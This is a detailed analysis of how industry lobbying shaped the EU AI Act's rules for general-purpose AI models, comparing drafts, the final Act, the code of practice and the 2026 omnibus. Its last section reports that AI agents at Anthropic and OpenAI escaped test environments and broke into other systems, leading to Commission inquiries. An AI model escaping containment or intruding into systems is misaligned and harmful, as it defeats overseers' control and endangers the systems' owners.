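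O had taken a quite different position while in government. At a technology conference in New York in 2022, he called for more regulation and said he would accept different rules in the EU and the United States as a result. The obvious explanation for his change of mind is his new job. A more charitable one is that he was speaking about AI in general, before ChatGPT and before anyone proposed Parliament's article on foundation models. He could have wanted more regulation and still disliked that particular rule. Either way, Mistral had an adviser with inside knowledge of the French administration, which is unusual for a company of its size.

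### Aleph Alpha and the October meeting

The German developer Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and Wissing, between June and November 2023. In August the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg, where he met the whole government. In papers sent to the government and obtained by LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models. The German government took the same position in November.

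In an internal memo of April 2023, before the run of meetings began, officials at the economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the media were covering the subject so widely. This gave the ministry its own reason to invite AI companies, so some of the twelve meetings may reflect the government's interest in Aleph Alpha as much as the company's efforts to gain access.

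In October, French, German and Italian officials met representatives of the technology industry to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Habeck said afterwards, "We need an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI." Within weeks the three governments were opposing the tiers together. The order of events doesn't show whether industry persuaded them at or before this meeting, or whether they already agreed and wanted to be seen with their companies.

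### The large American companies

The best documents on lobbying during the trilogues are papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta sent to member states. The Swedish government released them to Corporate Europe Observatory in response to freedom-of-information requests.

In early September Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's, but asked the negotiators to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company does not put on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta all objected to publishing a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data and resisted the duties on environmental impact. Meta's 134-page submission copied the negotiators' four-column table, which showed the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's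 versions side by side. It filled the column for the agreed text with "Meta's suggestion", which officials could have pasted directly.

Microsoft updated its position on 13 October, four days before the press reported the Presidency's tiers, and asked for the Act to focus on "the most capable category of models". Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. This is likely, although a company that follows the subject closely might have guessed where the negotiators were heading.

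Microsoft accepted legal duties for the most capable models and, as Wang notes, did not object to technical documentation or a compliance system. France, Germany and Italy wanted no legal duties of this kind for any model. On this point they were asking for less regulation than Microsoft had asked for in writing, so their paper does not seem to be simply a copy of the company's demands.

OpenAI had done most of its visible lobbying earlier. It registered seven meetings with MEPs in 2023. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said its staff had demonstrated ChatGPT to her, assured her they were doing all they could for safety, and asked for "flexibility". In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured European capitals and said OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days. Three weeks later Parliament voted for duties on foundation models.

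The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the Act had noticed the big American companies lobbying less towards the end of the negotiations, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. Green MEPs then asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The deal was a reason to ask, but the two companies shared an interest in lighter rules whether or not they had a secret arrangement.

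### Counting meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory also tried to measure the lobbying. For Parliament, it used records of MEPs' meetings that the website Parltrack had collected by 12 October 2023. It counted a meeting as about AI if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, then sorted the lobbyists by type.

| | Meetings on AI in 2023 | With companies and trade associations | With civil society |
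|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs | 277 | 185 (67%) | about one in ten |
| Senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 |

Between 2019 and 2022, 56% of MEPs' meetings on AI were with business. The busiest month was March 2023, when MEPs were proposing obligations for general-purpose AI, with 67 meetings. Google alone had ten meetings with the Commission, while all civil society groups together had twelve.

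In its March 2024 report, the group put the Commission figure at 78% and did not explain why this differed from the figure in its first report. The most likely reason is that the first report came out in November and could not cover the whole year. But the share would have fallen that far only if senior officials had held at least ten more meetings on AI, none of them with a company, or a larger number in which business was much less dominant than before. The group may also have changed its categories. A safer estimate is that business had roughly four-fifths of the meetings or more.

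Both figures show that companies had far better access than anyone else, but not what they achieved with it. Of the 277 meetings with MEPs, 225 took place before the vote in June, and Parliament then adopted duties that most of the companies opposed. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the lobbying still worked, because after the lobbying peaked in March, Parliament gave up treating general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. That may be so, but a count of meetings cannot separate the effect of lobbying from MEPs' own doubts. More importantly for the three-government paper, the count leaves out meetings with national ministries.

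The technology sector's lobbying budgets in Brussels rose 16%, from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. These are total budgets and do not show how much companies spent on the AI Act.

### Did the lobbying cause the paper?

Wang sought to explain why the EU softened its rules between June and December 2023. The thesis uses process tracing, which involves reconstructing a sequence of events and looking for evidence of each link between a suspected cause and the result. Wang tested three possible reasons small European companies succeeded where multinationals had failed: they had privileged access to their own governments, they used different arguments or tactics, or officials found them more credible. Wang rejected the second because both groups warned about European competitiveness and lobbied in private and in the press, but accepted the first and, more tentatively, the third. In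 Wang's account, Mistral and Aleph Alpha persuaded the French and German governments, which then changed the course of the negotiations in Brussels.

The order of events supports this. Mistral did not exist when the Council adopted its mandate, and Aleph Alpha's founder said before June 2023 that the company had not lobbied at all. But Wang takes the main facts about both companies' access from the same campaign groups, so the thesis does not independently confirm the groups' account. Wang also infers from the small number of public records that the multinationals lacked such access, although Altman met heads of government and Google and Microsoft were sending papers to member states. Wang admits that many documents are unavailable and that the evidence on credibility is indirect. Large and small companies also wanted much the same thing, so it is difficult to say which of them to credit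 for the softer rules.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, or bend it towards their own interests. The researchers looked for these in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Of the articles, 75 were Reuters stories, 26 of them from the months around the last trilogues and Britain's AI safety summit. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

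This is useful as a description of what journalists report, but it cannot show why France or Germany took a position. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The coding also needed a lot of judgement. Two people read each article independently, and in 35 of the 100 cases they had no mechanism in common until they discussed it. One category is "government adopting industry framing", and a coder could easily put Habeck's remark about innovation-friendly regulation there even if he had believed it all along.

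The main rival explanation is that the governments wanted domestic AI industries and would have resisted the rules regardless of who lobbied them. Much of the evidence comes from *Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna. France and Germany had committed money to AI before Mistral was founded and before the dispute began. France had been investing since 2018, more than €2.5 billion in all, and saw AI as a way to depend less on American and Chinese companies. Germany raised its planned AI funding from €3 billion to €5 billion in 2020.

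Haziyev used only documents, which show how governments justified a position better than they show who persuaded them to take it. The thesis also explains the differences between the two countries more easily than their agreement. It presents Germany as cautious and concerned with ethics and legal clarity, and a country with those concerns might have been expected to support duties for model developers.

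Industrial ambition alone does not easily explain the timing either. France already wanted national AI champions in the first half of 2022, when it held the Council Presidency and proposed duties for general-purpose systems. Because a Presidency is supposed to broker a compromise, that text may not show what France itself wanted. Still, something seems to have changed by the autumn of 2023, and the obvious explanation is the arrival of a French company that built such models. A government might protect such a company because the company asked or because it saw for itself what was at stake, and either motive would produce the same non-paper. Ministry drafts and correspondence from before and after the meetings with Mistral and Aleph Alpha could help distinguish the two.

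Italy's support for the paper is the hardest to explain. Corporate Europe Observatory names no Italian model developer with access comparable to Mistral's, and Confindustria had no agreed position to press on the government. The government may have wanted to support Italy's two largest partners, or hoped for a share in the industrial cooperation that the three governments had discussed in October.

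## The December 2023 deal compared with the industry's demands

On 28 November 2023, ten days after France, Germany and Italy circulated their paper, the Spanish Presidency sent the ambassadors a draft of the rules for general-purpose AI. The draft, document 16097/23 of the Council of the European Union, turned the October tiers into legal articles.

The Presidency needed the support of governments that did not want binding rules, and in its cover note it assured them that the draft contained "only very limited obligations". Two details look like concessions to the three governments. A footnote announced a recital on model cards, the main instrument in their paper. And developers that did not follow an official code of practice could show compliance in other ways, "including adherence to relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments". But these details only made it easier to meet duties that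 the three governments had not wanted at all.

The draft was partly unfinished and had a placeholder reading "will be added later" instead of a definition of a downstream provider. BusinessEurope correctly complained the next day that the Act did not define such roles.

The last trilogue began on 6 December and ended late on 8 December. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the law, counted 37 hours of negotiation. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online.

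### Four texts side by side

The last column follows the law as the European Parliament and the Council adopted it, Regulation 2024/1689.

| | Parliament's Article 28b | Three-government paper | 28 November draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of all foundation models, including open-source ones | Developers of foundation models, possibly only those that sign a code | Providers of all GPAI models, plus providers of some general-purpose systems | Providers of all GPAI models; fewer duties for open-source models below the upper tier |
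| Duties on all models | Reduce risks, govern data, test, save energy, document, manage quality, register; extra duties for generative models | Publish a model card | Evaluate and document the model, inform downstream providers, have a copyright policy, summarise training content, mark synthetic output | Document the model, inform downstream providers, have a copyright policy, summarise training content |
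| Duties on the upper tier | No upper tier | No upper tier | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity, help with codes | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; ensure cybersecurity |
| Threshold | None | None | 10^26 FLOPs, 10,000 business users or official designation | 10^25 FLOPs or official designation, guided by seven criteria |
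| Role of codes | No special role; technical standards supply the detail | Take the place of legal duties | Optional; following an approved code creates a presumption of compliance | Optional; providers may rely on a code until there is an official standard, but without that presumption |
| Sanctions | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | None at first | Up to "[X]%" of worldwide turnover | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

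The final Act sets a higher maximum fine than Parliament had proposed for foundation models, even though its duties on most models are much lighter.

### Changes in both directions

The negotiators cut the compute threshold to a tenth of the draft's figure. Engineers usually estimate training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, a computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in July 2024, therefore takes about:

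6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs

This is almost four times the final threshold of 10^25 FLOPs but well under half of the draft's 10^26. A model of this size would pass the final threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the draft's after about 41 trillion.

The draft also placed a model in the upper tier if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it, regardless of how much computation its developer had used. In the final Act, this user threshold appears only in Annex XIII, where reaching it creates a presumption that the model has a high impact on the market. That impact is one of seven criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. The others include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of registered end users.

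This change helped developers that sell moderately sized models to many businesses, as a company like Mistral could hope to do. It also makes it hard to say whether the upper tier grew overall. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that GPT-4 was the only system above the final threshold. The draft would very probably have covered GPT-4 too, because of its business customers.

The negotiators relaxed the rules for ordinary models in other ways. The draft required every provider to evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but the final Act requires this only of providers in the upper tier. Every provider's technical documentation must still include "the results of its evaluation", but providers below the threshold have no separate duty to evaluate their models. The negotiators moved the duty to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video from models to the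 finished AI systems that generate such content. They also removed from the chapter the draft's extra rules for general-purpose systems that customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose.

The final text is stricter than the draft for the upper tier. Developers must carry out adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, and assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Presidency had only asked governments whether they could accept including energy-use measurements in the codes for the upper tier. The final Act requires developers of all GPAI models, except open-source ones below the upper tier, to include known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation.

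Codes of practice also lost some legal weight. The text no longer included the clause on self-regulatory instruments or the presumption of compliance for developers that follow an approved code. If no adequate code was ready within a year of the law's entry into force, the Commission could write common rules itself.

### The demands, one by one

The negotiators rejected the industry's most basic demand, that the law impose no duties on models themselves. The Council's 2022 text would have exempted developers that forbade high-risk uses. The final rules contain no such exemption and require developers to document their acceptable use policies, among other things. The deal also included a separate class of "high-impact" models, which some associations had opposed.

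The deal partly met DigitalEurope's demand to limit the rules to transparency. Below the upper tier, developers mostly have to provide documentation, with the level of detail depending on the model's size and risk. But they also need a policy for complying with copyright law, which is more than a disclosure. In the upper tier, developers have to test their models and act on the risks they find.

Downstream companies got most of the information the ERT had requested. Annex XII, the minimum list for downstream providers, includes the type and origin of the data, the methods used to curate it, and the model's architecture and number of parameters. The corresponding list in the draft did not include the architecture or number of parameters. Annex XII omits the evaluation tests the ERT wanted, although the documentation as a whole must give customers a good understanding of what the model can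 and cannot do. Developers may protect their trade secrets.

This demand counts as met, but the start-up with the CV-ranking tool may still not learn how the model's developer checked for bias, which is what it most needs to know. The developer must include its methods for detecting bias in the file that the AI Office can request, but they are not on the minimum list of information for customers. If the start-up builds on an open-source model below the upper tier, the developer does not have to prepare either set of documents. To qualify for that exemption, it must have published the model's weights and information on its architecture and use.

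Google, Microsoft and Meta lost on copyright. The final Act requires developers to summarize all their training content, copyrighted or not, and to respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Both duties also apply to open-source developers.

The three governments and Bitkom had wanted codes instead of legal duties, but the Act imposes legal duties. A developer that stays out of the code must still satisfy the Commission that it complies with them. But the final arrangement is close to the more modest one that business leaders proposed in their June 2023 open letter. The Act states in one sentence that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and it leaves the details to a code that developers help write.

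### "Perfectly manageable" or gutted

On 11 December, BusinessEurope (2023) called the deal a positive step but worried that the negotiators had rushed it. Its director general, Markus J. Beyrer, feared that a lack of legal certainty would hold back investment, and hoped that guidelines and secondary legislation would make the rules clearer. Breton, by contrast, had praised the deal three days earlier for "clear definitions that give legal certainty to model developers".

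DigitalEurope was more hostile. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, asked, "We have a deal, but at what cost?" She said that the late attempt to regulate foundation models had overturned the use-based approach, and that companies would spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers.

The two European model developers sounded relieved by the final Act. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told *Le Monde* that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha cited "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory, which quotes both, called the outcome a major victory for the big technology companies and complained that it dropped most of Parliament's binding obligations.

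These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the speakers compared the deal with different things. DigitalEurope wanted a law about uses of AI, so any chapter on models was a defeat for it. The campaigners compared the deal with Article 28b, in which Parliament wanted to impose seven duties on every foundation model. Only the duty to provide documentation to downstream providers survived in recognisable form for nearly all models. Mensch and Andrulis probably compared the deal with the same article, but for them the cuts that angered the campaigners were good news.

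The campaigners' description fits ordinary models better than the most capable ones. Developers in the upper tier, for example, must report serious incidents, which Article 28b did not require. The upper tier also might not remain limited to American companies. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters and would have crossed the threshold if trained on about 13.6 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used for the largest model it released that month.

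BusinessEurope's complaint was mainly about clarity, and the Commission later addressed part of it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under its guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, falls just below this threshold at about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs. For many small developers, the threshold may matter more than anything the negotiators decided about the upper tier.

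### The code and its authors

The first Code of Practice was due in May 2025 under the Act, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties on GPAI models began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from model developers, other companies, academics and campaign groups.

Article 56 gives model providers a larger role than the other groups. It lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, academics and downstream companies "may support the process". The November 2023 draft had made a similar distinction. In April 2025 LobbyControl and its Brussels partners complained that model developers had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants had far less chance to influence the text. The law made this problem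 likely, since the companies that must follow the rules also have the most technical knowledge of how to apply them.

Some developers were also dissatisfied. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the whole code. Meta was still bound by the law after refusing, though it might not have been under the three governments' scheme.

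### The omnibus of 2026

When the EU reopened the Act in an "omnibus", a law that amends several others at once, industry was focused on other parts of the Act. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* asks Parliament and the Council to postpone deadlines and to let sectoral product laws deal with AI in machines, medical devices and radio equipment. It makes no request about the rules for GPAI models. It reuses the €319,000 estimate from 2021, this time correctly presenting it as an upper limit for a high-risk system, but again omits the condition about quality management systems.

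The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), in force since 27 July, gave industry part of what it wanted. The requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. Machinery moved to its own sectoral law, but medical devices and radio equipment did not.

The core rules on GPAI models stayed the same. *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOPs. However, lawmakers removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. They said formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect".

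Two other changes affect model developers. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising systems that developers build on their own models and sell, such as chatbots, with exceptions for regulated products and some public uses. It can also inspect the developers' premises. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system can now be fined if it does not agree in writing what information and technical access its customer will get. The original Act required this agreement, but its list of finable breaches did not include failing to make one. This change may help the CV start-up more than Annex XII does, though the start-up will have to wait until December 2027 for it.

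### The first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on GPAI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

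Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such tests, because the definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research and development before their release. The Presidency's draft of 28 November 2023 had a similar exception. But the negotiators then added "development" to the sources of systemic risk that developers in the upper tier must assess, and that word would have little purpose if the duties covered only the period after release.
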